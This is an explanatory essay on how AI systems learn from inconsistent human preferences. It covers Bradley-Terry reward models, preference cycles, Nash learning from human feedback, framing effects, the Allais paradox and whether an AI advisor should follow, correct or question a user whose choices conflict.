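1. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra output, reads a question and an answer and produces a score. At first the scores are arbitrary.
2. For each comparison, the formula gives the probability of the choice that the annotator actually made.
3. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. It is high when the scores make the annotators' choices look unlikely.
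4. The training program adjusts the reward model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this until it stops falling.

The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If annotators compare each pair of the three answers 100 times, A wins 90 times against B and 40 times against C, for a total of 130. In total, C wins 100 times and B wins 70. The scores that reproduce these totals are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

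| Comparison | Annotators | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The model ranks A first, C second and B last, although most comparisons favour C over A and B over C.

The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original model recommended each tariff equally often, a β of 1 would lead it to recommend A 48 percent of the time, C 31 percent and B 21 percent. With a β of 0.1, it would recommend A 98 percent of the time.

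### Why the scores never form a cycle

A reward model's scores for the answers to a question work as a utility function, so the ranking they produce is always transitive, even when the annotators' choices form a cycle. The model's formula also ties the strength of each preference to the strength of the others. For example, annotators favour A over B by 9 to 1 and B over C by 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these odds and predicts that annotators will choose A over C by 13.5 to 1, or 93 percent of the time, but they do so 40 percent of the time.

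Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain the conflict using the logarithms of the odds. Under Bradley-Terry, each of these is the difference between two options' scores, so they must add up to zero around any loop. For the three tariffs they add up to about 3. Collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model would not help. Even the best possible scores remove only 30 percent of the avoidable loss, which is the gap in loss between a model that gives every pair even odds and one that uses the true percentages.

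When the data don't fit the formula, the fitting procedure finds the closest match. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that this match gives more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. If annotators had compared A with B only a quarter as often as the other pairs, all three tariffs would have received the same score. If they had compared A with B even less often, the ranking would have reversed, with B first and A last, even though nobody had changed their mind about any pair.

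A good fit doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula always fits if the winning and losing answers to each question come independently from two sources. A developer can arrange this by having one program write good answers and another write bad ones.

With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by how often each wins overall, so it also doesn't always give the order that agrees with the most choices. Here it gives A, C, B, with A helped by its large win over B. That order agrees with 57 percent of the choices, while A, B, C and C, A, B each agree with 63 percent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, when comparisons are equal in number, the Bradley-Terry order matches that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below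 it.

This makes the ranking depend on which other answers are in the data. If annotators had compared only A and C, the reward model would have ranked C first. Including B puts A ahead of C, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. B acts like a decoy, but during training rather than when someone is choosing. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that example, two groups of users disagree about two answers, and adding a third that is nobody's favourite reverses the ranking of the original two.

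Transitive scores don't guarantee a transitive advisor. The reward model scores answers to a particular question, and "Should I take A or B?" is a different question from "Should I take B or C?" The formula doesn't connect the score for recommending B on the first question with the score for recommending it on the second. An advisor could therefore get the highest score on every question and still recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. The formula doesn't guarantee framing invariance either, because two wordings of a question are also separate inputs with separate scores.

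### Advice that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and estimates how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one to the other. The preference model can represent a cycle of preferences because it doesn't have to give each answer its own score.

They then look for a policy, meaning a probability of giving each answer, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

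choose π to maximize the lowest value of P(π over π′), across all rival policies π′.

A rival can always copy the policy and win half the time, so the highest win rate anyone can guarantee is 50 percent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For the three tariffs, the policy recommends C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each.

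Suppose a rival always recommends A. The policy's C answers win 60 percent of the time, its B answers win 10 percent, and its A answers tie, which counts as half a win. Its overall win rate is

2/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The result is also 0.5 against a rival that always recommends B or one that always recommends C. The policy can recommend C so often because a rival must recommend B to beat C, and B loses so badly to A that occasionally recommending A cancels the rival's gains from beating C.

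A developer who uses Bradley-Terry treats the cycle as error around a true order and averages it out. One who uses Nash learning accepts all three majorities as genuine and concludes that no single answer is best. Neither method uses the annotators' reasons for their choices.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy represents diverse preferences better than the policy that maximizes reward. In their example, three almost equally large groups each care about a different pair of answers, and the combined preferences form a cycle. If one group shrinks slightly, the reward-maximizing policy always gives one answer, and if that group grows slightly, it always gives another. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases. This stability depends on the cycle. Kim and colleagues, who proved the link with the Borda count, point out that with only two answers and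 a nearly tied vote, both methods always choose the answer slightly ahead.

Randomizing is also awkward for an advisor. Two users who asked Carla's question would get different advice half the time, and so would Carla if she asked twice. The developer could restore consistency by drawing one tariff at random and recommending it to everyone, but then a rival could recommend whichever tariff beats it.

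### Splitting preferences into an order and a cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores and adds a separate component for cycles. It relies on a mathematical result that preferences of this kind split in exactly one way into an ordered part, which comes from scores, and a cyclic part, in which every option's wins and losses cancel out on average. The split for the tariffs, in rounded log-odds, is as follows.

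| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Ordered part | 1.19 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Cyclic part | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordered part ranks the tariffs A, C, B, as Bradley-Terry did. With the cyclic part alone, each tariff would beat the next one around the loop 73 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues trained reward models with both parts and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. These models consistently did better than models with scores alone and than an earlier design without a separate ordered part. In one case, with a small language model, the gain was 1.23 percent. The team also reports especially good results on questions where several answers tie for best. Because a tie isn't a cycle, this makes the benchmark weaker evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

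How much of a cycle is visible also depends on how much detail the reward model represents. If it recorded only whether a tariff was fully renewable, it could not distinguish B from C. The data would then show A winning 65 percent of the time against the other two, with no cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that a more detailed representation loses less information but can reveal more cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

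The split measures the size of a cycle but doesn't explain it. A developer could make the advice consistent by keeping only the ordered part, but whether that is reasonable depends on what caused the cycle.

### Noise, bias and disagreement

Conflicting choices can come from random error, from framing and anchoring, or from disagreement between people who are each consistent. These causes look alike in anonymous comparisons, but a developer could tell them apart by asking more questions.

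| Source of the conflict | The same person answers again | The same person sees a new wording or anchor | Another person answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The answer may change | The answer may change | The answer may differ |
| Framing or anchoring | The answer stays the same | The answer may change | The answer is probably the same if the wording and anchor are |
| Disagreement | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | The answer may differ |

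Averaging many answers reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a framing effect that influences most annotators in the same direction. Suppose the answer that recommends tariff B describes it as "20 percent fossil" instead of "80 percent renewable". If this helps A win 90 percent of its comparisons with B, more annotators will only make the developer more confident in a misleading figure.

Disagreement can produce a cycle even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one annotator ranks the tariffs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century. The professor who changed her meeting place depending on her teaching days had the same three rankings, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether they come from one person whose situation changes or from three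 people with fixed views.

But disagreement among annotators can't fully explain the figures for Carla's question. The mixture test applies to a group of consistent people as well as to one person who switches between orders. These figures fail it because 90 plus 60 minus 40 is more than 100. If every annotator compared all three pairs, at least one in ten must have given cyclic answers.

Two very different groups of 100 annotators could have produced these figures:

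- In one group, 40 people rank the tariffs A, B, C, another 40 rank them C, A, B, and 10 rank them B, C, A. The remaining 10 choose in a cycle, as Carla does.
- In the other group, 60 people choose in Carla's cycle, 10 choose in the opposite cycle, and 30 rank the tariffs A, C, B.

In the mostly consistent group, A is a good compromise, because 80 people rank it first or second, while 40 rank C last. That supports A, which Bradley-Terry selects, over C, which Nash learning favours. In the mostly cyclic group, 70 people have no option they prefer to both of the others, and their cycles might come from a pricing rule like Carla's or from the wording of the answers. The developer would have good reason to question them further before recommending anything.

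Anonymous comparisons can hide important differences between groups of annotators, even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose half the annotators rank the tariffs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is everyone's second choice. If half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but A is everyone's second choice. A developer looking for a compromise would need to know which of these groups gave the answers.

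*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) with showing that binary comparisons alone generally can't reveal such hidden differences between people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the same work as a reason to collect richer feedback, and Raheja and Pochhi's survey reports that annotators need to rank at least three answers. In the tariff example, one full ranking from each annotator would be enough to tell the groups apart.

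Binary choices also don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90 percent of users slightly prefer one answer, and the other 10 percent find it offensive. The total harm to the minority outweighs the benefit to the majority, but direct preference optimization still favours that answer because it wins more comparisons.

### When the same person answers again

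Saravanan and colleagues show how to separate noise from stable disagreement by asking the same questions more than once. Two people may answer a question differently because of noise or stable disagreement, but when one person answers the same question in two different ways, the cause can only be noise. Subtracting the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other therefore measures the stable disagreement.

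For example, if 60 percent of annotators choose C over A, two annotators picked at random will disagree 48 percent of the time. If the same annotator, asked twice, also gives different answers 48 percent of the time, the disagreement is all noise. If annotators never change their answers, the disagreement comes entirely from stable differences between them.

Annotators may also have had no preference and chosen only because they had to. As many as 80 percent might have chosen at random, while the other 20 percent all preferred C. Repeating the question can't distinguish a missing preference from noise, but offering "neither" as an answer can. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer must do both to measure stable disagreement and missing preferences together.

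The method was tested only on simulated data. It assumes a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, but someone who remembers the first answer might repeat it just to appear consistent. The method also counts a stable framing effect as a genuine preference unless the developer changes the wording between questions.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected real answers of this kind. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the order of the patients and of their characteristics shuffled. The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

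Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were hard. In one hard pair, one patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain 20 years and had one dependent but had waited longer and could work more after the operation. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues estimate that, across both studies, people changed their answers to controversial questions about 10 to 18 percent of the time.

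Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer to give unusual answers than their usual ones. On one hard pair, for example, they took 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1. This fits Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' finding that people choose slowly when they are nearly indifferent.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each characteristic. On the hard pairs, answers were less stable when the two patients' fitted scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation may arise because the scores are based partly on the same unstable answers. But the correlation suggests that most of the changes were close calls, which are the kind of conflict that Bradley-Terry handles well.

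On the hard pair described above, about 63 percent of answers favoured the patient who would gain more years, so two different participants would disagree about 46 percent of the time. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that two answers from the same participant differed about 20 percent of the time. A little over half of the disagreement between participants therefore reflected stable differences of opinion, which a developer would erase by treating it all as noise.

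Most surveys of this kind ask each person only once, which can also affect what an AI system learns. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers and found significant differences between the predictions of models trained on the same person's answers from different sessions.

### What choices cannot reveal

Asking a person the same question repeatedly in different words can show that her answer depends on the wording, but not which answer reflects what she wants. Suppose Ana chooses surgery whenever she reads the survival leaflet and radiation whenever she reads the deaths leaflet. Several explanations predict exactly these choices.

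| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To live as long as possible | The deaths leaflet misleads her |
| To avoid an early death | The survival leaflet misleads her |
| To follow the leaflet she read last | She makes no mistakes |
| Nothing in particular | She chooses by habit |
| The opposite of what she chooses | She always picks the worse option |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even someone who knew what Ana would do in every situation could not work out what she wants from her behaviour alone.

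The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Once the program includes a description of Ana's behaviour, the last three explanations in the table add very little to its length. For example, the program can define her goal as doing whatever she does. A realistic explanation also has to describe how each leaflet affects her and by how much. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

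The proof assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, rather than prove, that a realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that people's judgments of rationality are complicated and variable, including the anchoring experiment with social security numbers. To correct for such an effect in Maria's case, an advisor would have to know how much of her 55 euros was due to the advert, which people can't reliably judge even for themselves.

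In practice, people constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. Developers can build such assumptions into an advisor too, so learning preferences is still possible despite the result, but they have to choose the assumptions and be able to defend them.

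The developer can assume framing invariance, meaning that wording has no bearing on what Ana wants. This rules out the explanation that she wants to follow the latest leaflet, but it doesn't settle whether her aim is a long life or avoiding an early death. Asking her would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the advisor has to assume that she understands her own wishes and that the question hasn't influenced her.

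Bradley-Terry also rests on the normative assumption that errors are random and become rarer as the difference in score grows. Any systematic error that annotators share then becomes part of the scores, and the trained advisor treats it as something people want.

### Models that include the errors

One alternative is to model how people actually decide. In earlier research on kidney allocation, some participants considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, while others counted how many characteristics favoured each patient. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can learn such rules. The model first simplifies each characteristic, for example by ignoring differences above a threshold, and then combines the results into a choice. It predicted people's decisions at least as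 accurately as earlier models.

However, a rule that predicts someone's choices may not be one she would defend. A person who treats one dependent and three dependents alike may think the number is morally irrelevant, or she may just be saving effort. The approach also assumes some consistency. It requires that presentation order make no difference, and that the chance of choosing x over z follow from the chances of choosing x over y and y over z.

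Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, go further by estimating a person's wishes and errors together. They allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, a person will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she will change her mind and take the $100.

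In one of their examples, an imaginary woman goes out to eat three times. She ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after taking a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A model that allows only random errors infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as a random error. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café but gives in to temptation when she passes the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

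Both figures are close to even, so three trips are weak evidence of what she wants. But they show that a sensible model can infer that someone prefers the option she chooses less often. To get this result, Evans and colleagues had to specify in advance which errors she might make, the mathematical form of her impatience, and how likely different strengths of preference were before she set out. If she has a bias that isn't on the list, the model will attribute its effects to her wishes, her beliefs or random error.

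They also had to assume that her preferences before discounting are the ones that count. Someone else could conclude from the same trips that she really wants doughnuts when she is outside the shop, and that the plans she made at home were the mistake. Economists have proposed various rules for deciding which of a person's conflicting choices should count, and an advisor that learns from behaviour has to adopt one, even if its developer never states it.

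## What an advisor owes a user whose preferences conflict

Suppose Nora owns a company that makes medical sensors and asks an AI advisor about two decisions. A buyer has offered $1 million for the company. If she waits a year instead, she has a 10 percent chance of selling it for $5 million, an 89 percent chance of selling it for $1 million and a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. She also owns an untested patent that she can license to either a hospital or a drugmaker. The hospital's deal has an 11 percent chance of paying $1 million, and the drugmaker's has a 10 percent chance of paying $5 million. Nora wants to sell the company now and license the patent to the drugmaker.

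The economist Maurice Allais devised these gambles in 1953, and most people choose as Nora does, according to Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. Expected utility theory can't account for both choices. Let u(1), u(5) and u(0) be the utilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing. If she prefers to sell now, then

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

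If she prefers the drugmaker, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are. A draw from 100 numbered tickets shows where the conflict comes from.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Wait | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
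| Hospital | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Drugmaker | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In each decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Nora picks, so under the independence axiom she should ignore them. Without those tickets, the two decisions are identical. Savage was using a table like this one when he "corrected an error" in his own choices, and he changed the choice that corresponds to Nora's patent. She could restore consistency just as well by keeping the drugmaker and waiting to sell the company.

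Nora's choices violate only the independence axiom, so an advisor can recommend exactly what she wants and still meet all three requirements, though this doesn't settle whether it should.

### Follow, correct or ask

If the advisor follows Nora, it recommends selling now and choosing the drugmaker. This respects both of her wishes, but it can lead to inconsistent advice if someone describes the patent deals differently. Suppose the patent must first pass a safety review, and has an 11 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the hospital pays $1 million for certain, while the drugmaker has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. The overall chances are the same as before, but Nora may now prefer the hospital's certain million, as most people did in Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game. An advisor that followed her again would break framing invariance.

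She could also lose money. If she already had the hospital's deal, she might pay a small fee today to switch to the drugmaker, then pay again to switch back once the patent had passed. She would have paid two fees to end up with the deal she started with. As with Carla's tariffs, she could avoid this by thinking ahead or keeping to a plan.

The advisor could instead correct her without telling her, by assigning her a utility function and recommending whatever has the highest expected utility. On average, waiting is worth $390,000 more than selling, and the drugmaker's deal is worth $390,000 more than the hospital's. A utility function that values every dollar equally therefore favours waiting and the drugmaker, while a sufficiently risk-averse one favours selling and the hospital. Either correction overrules one of her two wishes, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which one to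 overrule.

She may also have a reason that the advisor doesn't know about. Ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million might haunt her for years, while a failed patent would not. If so, those are different outcomes for her, and her choices fit expected utility theory. Distinguishing outcomes in this way also removes the cycle in the preferences of Broome's traveller.

Some philosophers think she needs no such excuse. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible gain in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Nora, and she squares the chances. Selling now has a value of 1, and waiting has a value of 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or 0.9901. The hospital's deal has a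 value of 0.11², or 0.0121, and the drugmaker's has a value of 0.10² × 2, or 0.02. Both of her choices therefore have the higher value. Thoma notes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) that several philosophers, herself included, have questioned whether Buchak's theory accommodates such patterns, or have pointed out the drawbacks of doing so. While the dispute lasts, an advisor that replaces Nora's choices without telling her is taking a side in it.

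If the advisor shows Nora the conflict and asks about it, she can give her reason, notice a mistake or decide that she doesn't care about the axiom. This takes her time, and the explanation can influence her. The ticket table makes the axiom look obvious by drawing attention to the one column where the options don't differ. The advisor should therefore also point out, in favor of her choices, that waiting puts a certain million at risk, while the patent will probably earn nothing whichever deal she signs. In experiments, many people kept their choices after seeing an argument against them. If Nora keeps hers, the advisor should follow them.

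When a user faces a large decision that she will make only once, asking her about the conflict in her preferences seems clearly better than silently correcting her. Asking makes less sense for hundreds of small decisions, where answering the questions could burden her more than the mistakes would.

### One choice or many

People often treat a single risk differently from a long series of similar ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would decline one toss but be more willing to accept a hundred. Each toss gains $125 on average, and someone who takes a hundred has only about a 7 percent chance of losing money overall.

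Under expected utility theory, a person who would decline a single toss however much she had already won or lost can't consistently accept a hundred. She would rather skip the hundredth toss whatever happened in the first 99, so she should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning she should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The economist Paul Samuelson made this argument about a colleague who had refused one bet but offered to take a hundred. Such a person can become consistent by accepting the single toss or by refusing the series, and the theory doesn't determine which.

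Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that the answer may depend on whose decision it is. In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Choosing the second accident would save 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator who faced this choice once could reasonably prefer to save one person for certain. A developer who programs an AI system to make the same choice a hundred times is in a different position. Always choosing the first accident would save 100 people, while always choosing the second would save 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

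Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An AI system that acts for the individual coordinator should be able to choose cautiously, while one that acts for developers or regulators should maximize the average. Neither the coordinator nor the developer is inconsistent, because each has only one of the conflicting attitudes, but the system has to follow one attitude or the other in each choice.

The aggregate view matters less when the riskier option has only a small average advantage. To make caution look even more reasonable, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three people to 34 percent, which gives an average of 1.02 lives. Over a hundred such choices, the riskier rule would still save fewer people than the cautious one about 46 percent of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 independent choices to reduce that chance to 1 percent.

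It also matters who receives the gains. Suppose a thousand owners in Nora's position follow the same advisor, and their results are independent. If they all wait, about 100 will get $5 million, 890 will get $1 million and 10 will get nothing. Together they will get about $1.39 billion, compared with $1 billion if none of them wait, but the winners don't compensate the ten who lost everything. A rescue service tries to save as many people as it can, so the total is a good measure of its success. But Nora has only one company, and a higher total for other owners is not a good reason for her to risk it.

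The aggregate view is much more relevant to a user who will face many similar risks herself. If she buys an extended warranty for every appliance, the advisor can add up what she is likely to pay and claim over twenty years. She may be willing to pay extra for certainty each time and still dislike the total.

Thoma gives reasons on both sides. Anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it considered from her own point of view, and companies and governments arguably shouldn't impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ. But developers determine thousands of results at once, and it is hard to ask them to adopt a cautious rule that would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. In a shorter article on the dilemma, Thoma suggests that the right answer may depend on the context. An advisor leaves the decision to the user, which is a reason to start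 from her point of view and to mention long-run results when she is likely to experience them.

### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two models for AI agents that act for people. A proxy represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, much as an assistant answering her email should write what she would have written. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets its attitude to risk, and the user chooses among the tools available.

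Retirement funds already offer such a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from an investment firm, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one. The largest losses would have been 14.0 and 44.4 percent, respectively. A user can choose between these portfolios without being able to describe her attitude to risk.

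Which model suits a user depends partly on why she avoids risks. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes a patient who must choose between losing two years of life for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 18. She would accept the certain loss, but someone choosing for her takes the gamble, and she loses no years. If she was cautious only to live as long as possible, she got what she wanted, but if she also minds being exposed to danger, she has lost something despite the good result. In that case, the usual reasons for respecting a person's values also apply to her attitude to risk. An advisor could ask Nora whether she would object to someone else taking a risk for her even if it turned out well.

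Even a developer who wanted to build a perfect proxy would have trouble measuring what to copy. Clatterbuck and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that an AI system can match a user's attitude to risk in fine detail:

- Different methods of measuring risk attitudes disagree. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method.
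- People are more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, and they tend to underestimate the difference.
- The same person can be bold about flights and cautious about pensions. In a large German survey, people's willingness to take risks in different areas, such as driving, health and finance, had correlations of about 0.5.
- No single theory describes everyone, or even one person all the time. Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

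A detailed model fitted to such answers would partly reflect the quirks of the questionnaire. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore lean towards the tool model. They suggest asking users how willing they are to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10, sorting them into five broad groups, and adjusting the result for each area of life. In the German survey of about 22,000 people, answers to this general question predicted behaviour fairly well. But nobody has yet shown that an AI system based on these groups serves users better, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for more research.

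Sorting users into broad groups would also correct Nora's preferences without anyone intending it. If each group has a single utility function, the advisor tells cautious users to sell and choose the hospital, and bold users to wait and choose the drugmaker. No group is advised to make the combination of choices Nora wants. A developer who uses such groups should at least let the advisor detect when a user's stated wishes don't fit her profile.

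Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that after a bad result, an AI agent could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether she still wants the agent to make decisions like that. This could work well for restaurant bookings, but Nora can sell her company only once, so an advisor has to ask her beforehand.

### What all her choices agree on

An advisor could rely only on the user's choices that never conflict, instead of correcting the ones that do. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule of this kind in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). By their criterion, x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever her other options and whatever the frame. A frame is any feature of the situation that affects her choice but not what she gets.

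The criterion never produces a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If someone were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because a better one would always be available. But she does choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be wrong.

Carla prefers tariff A to B, B to C, and C to A when she sees them in pairs. Suppose she picks B when she sees all three. By the criterion that one tariff is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, B is better than C, and C is better than A. But the criterion doesn't rank A and B, because she chooses A when she sees only those two and B when she sees all three. An advisor that followed this criterion would break transitivity, which requires B to rank above A. It could still recommend B, the only tariff that the criterion doesn't rank below another.

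The criterion avoids contradiction by giving less guidance, and with many frames it may give very little. Suppose Ana has four options, and each leaflet she reads gives her a different ranking of them, which she then follows whichever options are available.

| Leaflet | Ana's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Survival figures | Surgery, radiation, drug trial, no treatment |
| Deaths | Radiation, drug trial, surgery, no treatment |
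| Side effects | No treatment, radiation, drug trial, surgery |

The four options make six pairs. With only the first two leaflets, the criterion ranks four of those pairs, but not surgery against radiation, the pair she asked about. With all three leaflets, it ranks only one pair, radiation above the drug trial, so it no longer ranks any treatment above no treatment.

The criterion ranks two options only if the user prefers the same one under every wording, so adding wordings can only remove rankings. If each new wording had an independent 10 percent chance of reversing Ana's choice between two treatments, the criterion would have about a 12 percent chance of still ranking them after twenty wordings. An advisor can easily describe a decision in hundreds of ways.

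Bernheim and Rangel saw this problem and allowed for excluding choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. An advisor could ignore what Ana chose after reading one leaflet and count only what she chose after reading all of them. This would let the advisor reach some verdicts it otherwise couldn't, but someone has to decide which choices to exclude, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that Ana's choices alone can't settle that.

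Nora's case is different because she never chooses differently from the same pair of options. The criterion therefore supports both of her choices and gives no grounds for objecting to the combination. If the ticket table led her to pick the hospital, the advisor would have to decide whether the table was a new frame or had corrected a misunderstanding. If the table was a new frame, the criterion would no longer give the advisor any guidance on the patent.

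### No consistent person inside

Silent correction makes sense if Nora has consistent underlying preferences that mistakes keep her from acting on. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this view in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would choose. But psychology gives us little reason to think such an agent exists.

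"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a customer who takes cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit if it doesn't. The paper then considers a version of him with perfect attention, knowledge and self-control. This version can see how the display influences his desires, but it may still influence them, and he may not be able to work out which desire is the true one. So removing his errors doesn't guarantee that he will want the same thing whatever the display.

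Nora could be like this too. Even with unlimited attention and a perfect grasp of probability, she may still feel that a guaranteed million is special. To call that feeling an error, an economist has to assume the independence axiom, which is what her choices put in doubt. This argument is weaker for anchoring. If Maria offers more for a keyboard because of a number in an advert, she is unlikely to defend her offer once she notices the number's influence.

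In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People often construct their preferences on the spot from values that they can't reduce to one scale, and rationality doesn't require them to maximize expected utility. They think an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role rather than match a user's preferences, and that the people affected could negotiate and agree on those standards.

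For Nora, this might mean what she would expect from a good human financial adviser, who would explain the 1 percent chance of getting nothing, check whether she could live with it and disclose any commission on the sale. The adviser could do all this without a complete ranking of her options, but would still need to know whether she hopes to retire or start another company. Her preferences would therefore remain important evidence even if matching them were no longer the goal. The people who negotiate the standards would also have to decide what the adviser should do when her wishes conflict, and they might well choose one of the three policies.

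### When correction helps

Defenders of correction can accept much of this. In *On the Econ Within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that economists can try to remove mistakes from people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. If Nora thought waiting carried no risk, an advisor could correct her without any theory about her hidden self.

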